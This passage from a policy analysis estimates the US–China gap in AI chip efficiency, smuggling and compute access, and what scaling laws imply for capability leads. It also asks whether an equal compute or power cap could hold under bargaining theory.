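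So the American lead in hardware efficiency at these sites in late 2026 is roughly threefold, less than half the per-chip gap. At 40% improvement a year, a threefold lead equals a little over three years of progress. That fits Epoch AI's separate judgement that Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by three to four years.

The gap may soon grow. Epoch AI's projections for Horinger imply that the next large building, which will use Ascend 950 chips, would add about 37,000 H100-equivalents for 135 megawatts. That is 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, up from 2.1 at present, and would make the building less than a fifth as efficient as Colossus 2. The comparison somewhat understates the new chip's efficiency, because it can calculate in 4 bits and the 910C cannot do so natively. Still, it suggests that a lagging state's efficiency can fall when it loses access to foreign factories.

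### The gap in total output

Total output depends on the quality and number of chips. The estimates below differ mainly in their assumptions about how many chips Huawei can make.

| Estimate | Assumption about Huawei | Huawei's output of AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations, median case | 1 million chips in 2026, 2 million in 2027 | Under 3% of Nvidia's in 2026, 1% in 2027 |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high case | 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026, 4 million in 2027 | 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
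| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 1.5 million chips in 2026 | Just under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 |
| Epoch AI, Chinese-made memory only | Output follows the supply of Chinese high-bandwidth memory | Around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 |
| Institute for Progress, cited by Feith | 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026 | 1% to 2% of US output in 2026 |

The widely repeated figures of 5% and 2% are therefore McGuire's generous case for Huawei. That case was about right for 2025, when Huawei shipped 805,000 chips according to SemiAnalysis, twice McGuire's median assumption. Epoch AI's figure for 2026 falls halfway between the two cases.

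Much of that output used foreign parts that Huawei may not be able to replace. In 2024, Huawei bought around $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC through a shell company. Chinese firms also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips Epoch AI estimates for that year, only about 240,000 use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, and another 750,000 use a slower kind.

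News from the second half of 2026 is consistent with a shortage. In August, Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reported that domestic chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200. In September, Huawei presented an accelerated roadmap that would bring its next chip, the Ascend 960, to market in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Huawei now promises a sevenfold gain in performance over two generations. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, took the new roadmap into account and still expected Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030. A sevenfold gain on the Ascend 950 would bring Huawei to about 14 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per second, roughly what Nvidia's B300 already achieves.

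### Trading electricity for chip quality

Huawei is extending the approach behind CloudMatrix to much larger systems. Its new SuperPoD system is meant to link 8,192 chips, and a version with 15,488 is planned for late 2027. By comparison, Nvidia has 72-chip systems in which any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed.

Huawei arranges the chips in layers, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in total, because it can't give every chip in such a large system a full-speed connection to every other. Nearby chips exchange data quickly, but data sent between distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested. The design works well when software can keep most traffic between nearby chips. It suits, for example, a model built from many specialised parts, or "experts", only a few of which work on each word. Spreading the experts over thousands of chips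 gives the model more memory and leaves each chip with less to do.

The approach has gone further in running models than in training them. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia. TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to answer users' requests, with no current plan to train on them. Those chips would equal about 80,000 H100-equivalents and would draw around 285 megawatts at the power per chip implied by Horinger's next building. Colossus 2 would need about 55 megawatts for the same rated compute.

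China is better placed than most countries to make up for lower chip quality with more electricity. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) compare China with the G7 and its partners layer by layer in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*. They rate China ahead in energy and the G7 group dominant in semiconductors. But extra electricity only helps if China has enough chips to use it. Even under McGuire's generous assumptions, Huawei would make only about 600 of the 8,192-chip systems by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 of its smaller systems.

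### Could a rival stand still for a decade?

China's hardware efficiency would stagnate for ten years only if SMIC stopped refining its processes, Huawei's designs stopped improving, China failed to build its own EUV machines, and foreign chips stopped arriving.

Current plans already contradict the first two conditions, though the efficiency gains look modest. SMIC's next process should raise transistor density by about 20%. Much of the remaining improvement on Huawei's roadmap comes from fitting more or larger pieces of silicon into each chip. That makes the chip faster, but it also draws more power, so a sevenfold gain in speed does not mean a sevenfold gain in efficiency. Better support for low-precision arithmetic saves energy, but Huawei can make that gain only once or twice.

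Huawei's largest bet is LogicFolding, which stacks layers of transistors to shorten the wires between them. Huawei reports that its first phone chip to use the technique needs 41% less power. If the chip does the same work, it is about 1.7 times as efficient, a gain equal to a year and a half of the leading trend. The technique is harder to apply to AI chips. An Ascend chip draws hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip, so heat builds up in the stack. Larger chips are also more likely to contain defects. Epoch AI calculates that a manufacturing process that yields 70% good phone-sized pieces would yield only 12% at the size of a large AI chip, and about 1% of two-layer stacks would have both layers working. Huawei plans its first stacked Ascend for 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship a stacked chip with much denser transistors.

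Lithography is the largest uncertainty for a long agreement. Epoch AI expects China to have no domestic EUV machines in production before 2030. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. The prototype generated EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for them by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even if working chips came several years after that, they would still arrive during an agreement that ran from 2027 to 2037.

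Domestic investment also affects how soon China could fill an allowance. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to increase its production of high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. Under optimistic assumptions for the whole industry, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. At its 2026 rate of 880,000 a year, Huawei would need almost six years to fill a performance cap of five million H100-equivalents. At the 2030 rate, it would need less than six months, even if its chips were still years behind Nvidia's.

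Analysts disagree on whether the controls speed up this investment. Epoch AI describes a possible feedback loop in which Chinese developers, short of foreign chips, adapt their software to Ascend and show Huawei what to fix. Feith denies that controls drive Chinese self-reliance, pointing out that China came to dominate batteries, solar panels and drones without comparable US controls. Both views can be partly right, because scarcity gives Chinese companies a reason to work harder while the lack of EUV machines limits what that work can achieve.

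Starting from today's threefold lead, the possible outcomes under an equal power cap are far apart:

- If China stays about three years behind and both sides improve by 40% a year, the lead is still threefold after ten years.
- If China improves by 20% a year, the lead grows to 6.5-fold after five years and 14-fold after ten.
- If China stands still, the lead reaches 16-fold after five years and 87-fold after ten.

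The second path is the most plausible through 2030, because SMIC is advancing in small steps and Huawei relies on bigger chips. After 2030, much depends on EUV lithography. An 87-fold lead would require a blockade to hold for a decade, which the existing one has not done.

### How foreign chips and cloud access narrow the gap

A state with less efficient hardware does not need to make efficient chips if it can get the leader's. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China through 2025, about a third of the country's compute. This figure blends two estimates. The first counts chips that indictments and news reports describe as leaving the legal supply chain, then allows for undetected cases (median 530,000). The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each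 one sold (median 700,000). The main unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected, which could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

Later evidence supports the general picture. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that smuggling had probably occurred, according to Associated Press' *Jensen Huang concedes that computers with Nvidia’s chips have been improperly diverted* (2026). The affair could lead to tighter enforcement, and PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) describes a growing debate over whether the US government is doing enough.

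Under a power cap, smuggled chips both add compute and raise the average efficiency of a country's stock. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from the Blackwell generation. If a third of a country's compute ran on chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, and the rest on Ascends that used two kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the average would be about 1.6 kilowatts. The American lead would then shrink from threefold to 2.3-fold.

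Legal sales have the same effect, and governments can allow or block them. Before the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, China had imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. The US allowed sales again in July, but China then restricted imports. Washington approved the more powerful H200 in December 2025, but Feith notes that China had received none by April 2026, perhaps because some officials in Beijing wanted Chinese companies to rely on Huawei. Epoch AI found that Huawei became the largest source of AI compute in China, measured by rated speed, during the pause in Nvidia's exports. China's efficiency gap is therefore partly due to its own policy.

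Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. US rules generally allow this, and for about a year an apparent gap in the rules also let Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia buy Blackwell servers. The Commerce Department said in May 2026 that such sales need a licence. ChinaTalk estimates that China can use about an eighth of the world's AI compute, including rented chips. Rented chips are as efficient as the leader's own, and they run on another country's electricity. A cap that covered only data centres on a state's own territory would not include them. But after a breakout, the leader could cut off this access, just as it could stop selling chips.

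Manufacturing tools offer a more lasting way to catch up than finished chips. Feith calls them possibly the most important issue in export control, because China can use them to make chips for years, and complains that Dutch and Japanese companies still sell China much of what it needs. Export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond stacked layers of silicon. At Besi, a leading maker of these machines, China's share of sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

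### Whether AI-designed chips could widen a lead

All of these projections extrapolate from past rates of improvement, which AI itself could change. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), published by the research group Forethought, describes a feedback loop in chip technology, in which AI systems design better chips, and those chips run more and better AI systems that design the next chips. This loop would run more slowly than one in software, because a factory has to make each new design, but faster than one that depends on building more factories.

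If the loop raised the leader's rate of improvement from 40% to 100% a year, a laggard that made no improvements would be 32-fold behind after five years instead of 5.4-fold. The leader would also reach the limit of CMOS efficiency sooner. If efficiency has followed the 40% trend since 2023, the central estimate leaves about 70-fold of CMOS headroom at the end of 2026. Doubling efficiency every year would use that up in just over six years, and the laggard could then start to close the gap.

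AI might help the laggard as well as the leader. Better chip designs do not require EUV machines, so a laggard with capable AI could use it to get more from its existing factories. This is realistic for China, whose models are close to American ones. Manufacturing improvements are harder to share, since SMIC cannot use a process that needs machines it doesn't have. AI would therefore probably widen a lead most if it sped up the development of new manufacturing processes, and least if it mainly improved circuit layouts.

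Under a power cap, each gain in efficiency would give the leading state more compute for designing its next chip, so its lead could keep growing. A performance cap would hold that compute constant and slow this feedback loop, unless the agreement exempted chip design.

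## How much capability extra compute buys

A compute advantage matters only if the leader can turn it into more capable AI, and returns to compute diminish steeply, so a state with five times its rival's compute does not get models five times as good. Researchers describe the relationship between compute and capability with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs.

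### What scaling laws predict

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Much of the second stage, post-training, is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model practises tasks and the developer rewards good results.

Scaling laws mostly describe pretraining, where the measure of success is called loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it: find the probability that the model gave to each correct token, take the negative logarithm of each, and average the results. A lower loss means better predictions. A simple scaling law has the form:

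loss = irreducible loss + constant × compute^(−α)

The irreducible loss reflects the unpredictability of text itself, which no amount of compute can remove. The exponent α determines how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) use an irreducible loss of 1.9 and measure an exponent of 0.093. They note that an influential 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154, using different data and a different way of dividing text into tokens.

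Suppose the laggard's best model has a loss of 2.4, of which 0.5 is reducible, and the leader uses the same methods with more compute.

| Leader's compute relative to the laggard's | Leader's loss if α = 0.093 | Leader's loss if α = 0.154 | Cut in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.40 | 2.40 | None |
| 5-fold | 2.33 | 2.29 | 14% to 22% |
| 30-fold | 2.26 | 2.20 | 27% to 41% |

With the lower exponent, the laggard's model gives the correct token a typical probability of 9.1%. The leader's model gives it 9.7% with five times the compute and 10.4% with 30 times.

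Small differences in loss like these can go with large differences in ability. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute raises a model's performance by about one standard deviation of human ability, based partly on how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did in exams. At that rate, a 5-fold advantage would add 0.7 standard deviations, enough to lift an average candidate above about three quarters of the others, and a 30-fold advantage would add about 1.5, enough to beat 93%. The estimate is very uncertain, and exam results are only a rough guide to what a model can do in a laboratory or an army.

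### Converting compute into months

A lead can also be expressed as the time the laggard needs to reach the leader's present position:

catch-up time in years = ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly growth in the laggard's effective compute)

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better algorithms also made a given amount of compute 2.8 times as effective each year, while Gundlach and colleagues' own reconstruction gives 2.1 times.

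| What improves while the laggard catches up | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to make up a 5-fold gap | Time to make up a 30-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and algorithms, with no cap | 11.6-fold | 8 months | 17 months |
| Algorithms only, at Ho and colleagues' rate | 2.8-fold | 19 months | 39 months |
| Algorithms only, at Gundlach and colleagues' rate | 2.1-fold | 26 months | 55 months |

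For a tenfold compute advantage, the formula gives a lead of 11 months (first row). This roughly agrees with Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which equates the same advantage with a lead of one to two years.

The other rows describe a laggard under a power cap whose chips do not improve. The same compute ratio represents a longer lead in this case, because the laggard cannot close the gap by building larger data centres. Still, ten years without hardware progress would produce a gap of about 30-fold but leave the laggard only three to five years behind in capability. This assumes that the laggard keeps learning better algorithms at the historical rate and that they work equally well at its scale.

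### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argues that progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI. OpenAI measured the losses on its own unpublished code, so they are not comparable with those in the example above. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

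If those figures are a guide, a few hundredths of loss can separate a model that makes discoveries from one that does not. How long such a gap takes to close depends on the pace of progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A gap of 0.05 would take more than two years to close at the earlier pace and about four months at the later one.

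The acceleration does not show that compute has become more productive. *gw's Shortform* (2026), written under a pseudonym, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP. OpenAI has not published the FLOP figures, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall in loss came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

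Loss also doesn't measure gains from post-training. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's losses barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the company's progress in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and its successor o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's loss curve in December, notes the same limitation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

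*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) compares models that anyone can download, matched by pretraining loss, on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Newer models scored higher at the same loss, and these gains came about half as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). As a rough estimate, a laggard that lacked the compute for larger pretraining runs might therefore keep improving at about half the usual pace. But reinforcement learning uses the same chips, so the leader would have more compute for that stage too.

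### How far better algorithms can replace compute

Ho and colleagues based their estimate on more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It means that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. The 95% interval for the yearly efficiency gain is 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, so even the original estimate is very uncertain. Over the whole period, the estimate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold.

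Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce that gain by removing individual improvements from a small modern model and measuring how much extra compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten, so something else had to explain the rest of the gain.

The researchers conclude that the largest gains depend on scale. They trained LSTMs, an older kind of language model, and transformers, the design behind today's models, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimate that switching to an early form of transformer reduced the compute needed 352-fold. Including a better balance between model size and data,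 they account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Scale-dependent changes make up 88% of that gain, measured logarithmically.

The extrapolation is long, because the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The experiments also left out improvements in training data, and a small error in the measured exponents would change the total considerably. But another correction gives a similar rate. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Whitfill, which suggests that Ho and colleagues may have overestimated the total about tenfold because the newest algorithms also tended to run on the most compute. Correcting for that would leave a gain of about 2,200-fold over 11 years, or about twofold a year.

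Scale dependence would worsen a laggard's position under a cap. If algorithms improve mainly because developers try them on larger and larger runs, a state whose compute is frozen would gain less from them each year. Gundlach and colleagues say that energy limits, chip shortages or regulation could slow algorithmic progress for this reason. They estimate that at very small scales the gain over the same period was perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give over ten years. Under a power cap, the leader's compute would keep growing with its hardware efficiency, so it could still find and use algorithms that only help at larger scales.

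It is uncertain how large this effect would be. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) shows how to correct for it, using invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The second model would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP with the 2025 methods, so the new methods appear to reduce the compute needed by a little over a factor of three. But if the company tests the new methods at 10²⁵ FLOP, it might find that the old ones would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match them, a reduction by a factor of 2.5. Davidson expects the actual correction to be small because companies probably compare each year's methods with the previous year's, not with those of a decade ago. Companies have the data to check this but have not published it.

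### Who benefits when efficiency improves

Better chips and algorithms make a given capability cheaper, which might seem to help whoever is behind. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that this is only half of what happens. They distinguish two effects:

- The access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
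- The performance effect raises the level that a given budget can reach.

Efficiency improvements let more developers match the previous best performance, but developers with the largest budgets use the same improvements to move further ahead. They are therefore the first to find each new capability, including dangerous ones, and they keep their lead until performance approaches a ceiling. For example, once a model recognises 99% of handwritten digits, extra compute barely improves its accuracy, and smaller developers catch up.

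Pilz and colleagues' basic model gives everyone the same technology but different budgets. An equal cap on computing speed would give both states the same budget. New algorithms would then raise both states' performance equally if both had them. The access effect would remain a problem because it would bring dangerous capabilities within reach of small clusters outside the cap. Scale dependence would reduce that risk because small clusters would gain less from new algorithms than large ones.

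Under an equal power cap, the leader corresponds to the large investor in Pilz and colleagues' argument. Each shared algorithm helps both states, but the leader still reaches every new capability first. If an algorithm raised the scaling exponent from 0.093 to 0.12, both states' models would improve, but the laggard would be further behind, because a 5-fold compute advantage would cut the reducible loss by 18% instead of 14%.

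A training threshold acts as an artificial ceiling on pretraining, which leaves the leader only its advantage in experiments and copies.

### Running more copies

A state with more compute can run more copies of a model, an advantage that the model's loss does not measure. For work that divides into independent pieces, such as translating intercepted messages, a state with 5.4 times the compute gets about 5.4 times as much done with the same model. Returns diminish only when the work runs out or something else becomes the limit, such as the number of people available to act on the results.

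A state can also use the extra compute to let each copy reason for longer. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Ho and Berg that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although each answer costs much more. The gain probably depends on the model. In a December 2026 note, METR hypothesizes that some models make better use of additional output than others, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If this is right, a leader with a better model would also get more from each extra hour of computation, so its two advantages would multiply.

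### Automated AI research

AI research is the use of compute that could turn a moderate lead into a decisive one, because it produces better AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) discusses a METR investigation of Anthropic and concludes that AI has already pushed the company past its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.

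A pseudonymous blogger reads the evidence differently in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, pointing out that OpenAI's rate of progress doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. On this view, Anthropic may have sped up because it started using reinforcement learning in the same way, but later. Epoch AI also found that the best index scores began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, before AI agents could have done much research.

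For a compute cap, the important question is whether AI research can keep accelerating when compute does not grow. Davidson describes the condition with a ratio:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is above 1, each round of improvement produces a larger one, and progress accelerates even on a fixed stock of chips. If r is below 1, diminishing returns slow progress. In the curves Davidson shows, the accelerating cases rise steeply within five to eight months of full automation. Under a cap, a 5-fold compute ratio puts the laggard 19 months behind, so it would not yet have automated its research when the leader's progress began to rise steeply. If r is below 1, the leader would keep an ordinary 19-month lead.

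Experiments also need compute, so additional AI researchers may have to wait for chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that added AI labour has roughly doubled the speed of research without hitting that limit. This rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but Davidson still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later. If it does, a leader with several times the laggard's compute would benefit from having both more AI researchers and more chips to test their ideas.

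### Military and cyber operations

Pilz and colleagues observe that a small relative advantage can bring a large reward in zero-sum competition, where one side gains only by beating the other. Their examples are trading, law and entertainment, but the point also applies to parts of war. When two automated systems try to detect and target each other, the slightly better one may win most encounters, even though the extra compute hardly lowered its model's loss.

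In cyber operations, the effect of extra compute depends on what the model can already do. Suppose each independent attempt to break into a network has a 1% chance of success. A state that can make 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, while a state with a 5.4-fold advantage could make 540 attempts and would have a chance of more than 99%. If each attempt had a 10% chance, 100 attempts would almost certainly be enough, and the leader's extra attempts would add very little. If the model could not find a way in at all, neither state would succeed however many copies it ran. Extra attempts therefore matter most for attacks that a model can carry out but rarely does. For harder attacks, the outcome depends on which state first has a model capable of them.

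A state with better models can also use them for defence, by finding and repairing weaknesses before its rival discovers them. Pilz and colleagues warn that this does not work in every domain. They cite a 2019 review in which Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the effect of greater investment on the balance between attack and defence varies widely between technologies, and that in missiles it probably favours the attacker. Even a much better model might not find a cure for a biological agent that a weaker model designed.

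Model quality is also only one part of military strength. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models one or two years behind America's while putting them into drones, robots and missile targeting sooner. For such uses, improvements to a model matter less once it is good enough, and factories matter more. According to the essay, the strategy would fail if American models reached superintelligence during those one or two years.

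### How far Chinese models lag

Measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models in 2026 disagree because they use different tests.

| Date | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | US government benchmark suite, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, citing the LiveBench ranking | 6%, down from 9% in May |
| October 2026 | Figure in Chinese state media | About 3% |
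| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 18 points (47 against 65) |

The April figure comes from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Bloomberg's figures appear in ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and the October figure appears in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The December scores come from Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first in December, and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, ranked twelfth.

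Percentages can make a gap look small, because two models that both solve most of a test get similar scores even if one is much more capable. Developers also choose favourable tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). CAISI's estimate of the gap in months is the most useful here, though CAISI is part of the US government, which is one of the two competitors. CAISI (2026) later assessed another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, and found that it was probably the best open-weight model at its release but still behind the American frontier.

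The gap appears to have widened late in the year. It was only 4 points on the Artificial Analysis index in January. Part of the increase reflects a new version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and to complex tasks for AI agents, where Chinese models do worse. But Huxiu reports that the best American score rose by 7 points in just over a month, while the best Chinese score rose by 1. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, November 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

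Chinese models have also lost much of their price advantage. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at an average cost of $1.01 per task, and the Chinese model GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. Prices include profits and depend on how much text a model writes, so this fivefold difference doesn't measure the difference in chips. But it suggests that, on the same budget, a Chinese user could run fewer copies of a weaker model.

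### Why the lag is not larger

Huxiu cites an estimate that a leading American developer has more than 36 times as much compute as DeepSeek. By the arithmetic for a world without caps, a gap that large should produce a lag of about 18 months, twice the observed lag.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, probably explains part of the difference. By buying those outputs, the weaker developer gets some of the benefit of the compute spent on the stronger model without repeating all the trial and error that went into it. No published figure shows how many months this saves. Ahmed and Huxiu both list new restrictions on distillation among the reasons for China's recent difficulties, but export controls and rapid American releases also had an effect in the same months.

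Under a compute cap, other states could still distill the leader's best models if the leader sold access to them. This would reduce the leader's advantage in model quality, but not its ability to run more copies. The leader could keep its best models private, but it would lose the revenue from selling access. It would have the most reason to do so if it used the models for military work or AI research.

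### Why the gap cannot isolate hardware efficiency

The lag of Chinese models does not show what a hardware efficiency lead would do under an agreement. No cap was in force, and the United States had far more chips as well as better ones. Its roughly sevenfold advantage in total compute would by itself predict a lag of about ten months, close to what CAISI measured. Many Chinese developers also trained on American chips they had bought, smuggled or rented, so the efficiency of Huawei's chips had little effect on how good those models were. Differences in data, staff and money also affected the lag.

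The same formula can at least estimate the effect of efficiency alone. If the two states differed only by today's threefold gap in computation per watt, the less efficient state would be about five months behind while compute kept growing without limits. If an equal power cap kept the gap at threefold and that state could catch up only through better algorithms, it would be 13 to 18 months behind.

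## What bargaining theory says about a deal when power is shifting

A state deciding whether to join an agreement has to consider where it will stand in ten years as well as where it stands today. If an equal cap on electrical power leaves the laggard a year behind at the start and further behind each year, the leader may later demand better terms or leave. Political scientists have studied this problem since the 1990s, mostly to explain why wars happen.

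Wars are puzzling because they destroy things that both sides value. In an example from *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a country with an 80% chance of beating its neighbour could agree to split the issues at stake roughly 80–20, and both would avoid the losses from fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational states might fight anyway. They may disagree about their relative strength, because each has reasons to hide or exaggerate its own. Or they may agree about their relative strength but be unable to rely on each other to keep a bargain, which is known as the commitment problem.

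A commitment problem arises when one side is getting stronger and cannot credibly promise not to demand better terms later. Fearon stresses that the declining state may go to war even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept later. In 1914, for example, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon doesn't think this problem caused the war by itself, but it made German leaders more willing to risk one.

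Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism explains several other kinds of conflict, including first strikes and disputes over strategic territory. In each case, bargaining fails when power shifts in one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side gets as much as it could secure by fighting.

### A condition for keeping the deal

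For an agreement on compute, the equivalent of war is a race in which both states abandon the limits and build as fast as they can. Suppose the states divide a stream of benefits worth 1 per period, and a race would decide who gets the whole stream from then on. Four numbers describe the situation:

- p is the leader's chance of winning a race that starts now.
- D is the amount by which that chance rises before the next period.
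- d is the discount factor. If d is 0.9, a benefit next period is worth 90% as much as the same benefit today, and the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − d), or 10.
- c is what a race costs each side, paid once.

If the laggard races now, it can expect (1 − p)/(1 − d) − c. If it waits, a race next period would give it only (1 − p − D)/(1 − d) − c, and the leader will then offer it no more than that. So the most the leader can offer for waiting is the whole of today's stream, followed by those worse terms:

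1 + d × [(1 − p − D)/(1 − d) − c]

The laggard keeps the deal if this is at least as much as it would get by racing now, which simplifies to:

d × D/(1 − d) ≤ p + (1 − d) × c

The left side is what the laggard loses because its position weakens. On the right, p is the extra share of today's stream that the leader can give up, and (1 − d) × c is what the laggard saves by delaying the cost of a race by one period. Fearon derives the same condition but writes it in terms of the leader's chances before and after the shift.

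With d = 0.9, p = 0.5 and c = 0, if the leader's chance of winning jumps by 0.3 at once, the left side is 2.7 and the right side is 0.5, so the deal fails. To stay in, the laggard would need to receive, in the first period, 3.2 times everything there is to divide in that period. If the same rise is spread over ten periods, at 0.03 per period, the left side is 0.27 and the deal holds. With these values, the deal fails if the leader's chance rises by more than about 0.056 in the first period.

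Even in the slow case, the leader has to compensate the laggard with 77% of the stream in the first period, although the two sides have equal chances in a race at that point. The laggard's share then falls by three percentage points a period, to 50% in the tenth, and drops to 20% once the leader's chances stop rising.

### How much the result depends on the assumptions

Patience makes the deal harder to keep, because a more patient laggard cares more about the worse terms it will get later. With d = 0.95, even a rise of 0.03 per period breaks the deal.

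The condition also assumes that the leader dictates all later terms. Powell instead lets the declining state, here the laggard, make the offers and keep whatever both sides save by not fighting. With a one-off cost, the right side then becomes p + (1 + d) × c. Who sets the later terms matters a great deal if a race is costly. If the leader sets them, the deal survives the sudden jump of 0.3 only if a race costs each side at least 22, which is more than twice the value of the whole stream. If the laggard sets them, a cost of about 1.2 is enough.

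Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that this theory doesn't explain how fighting resolves the commitment problem. The objection applies strongly to AI. A laggard gains from racing early only if the result lasts, and a lead in AI models has so far lasted months. If the loser of a race could catch up a few years later, racing early would be worth less than the condition implies. The assumption that the result lasts is more reasonable if the winner reaches superintelligence and can use it to stop anyone else from reaching it.

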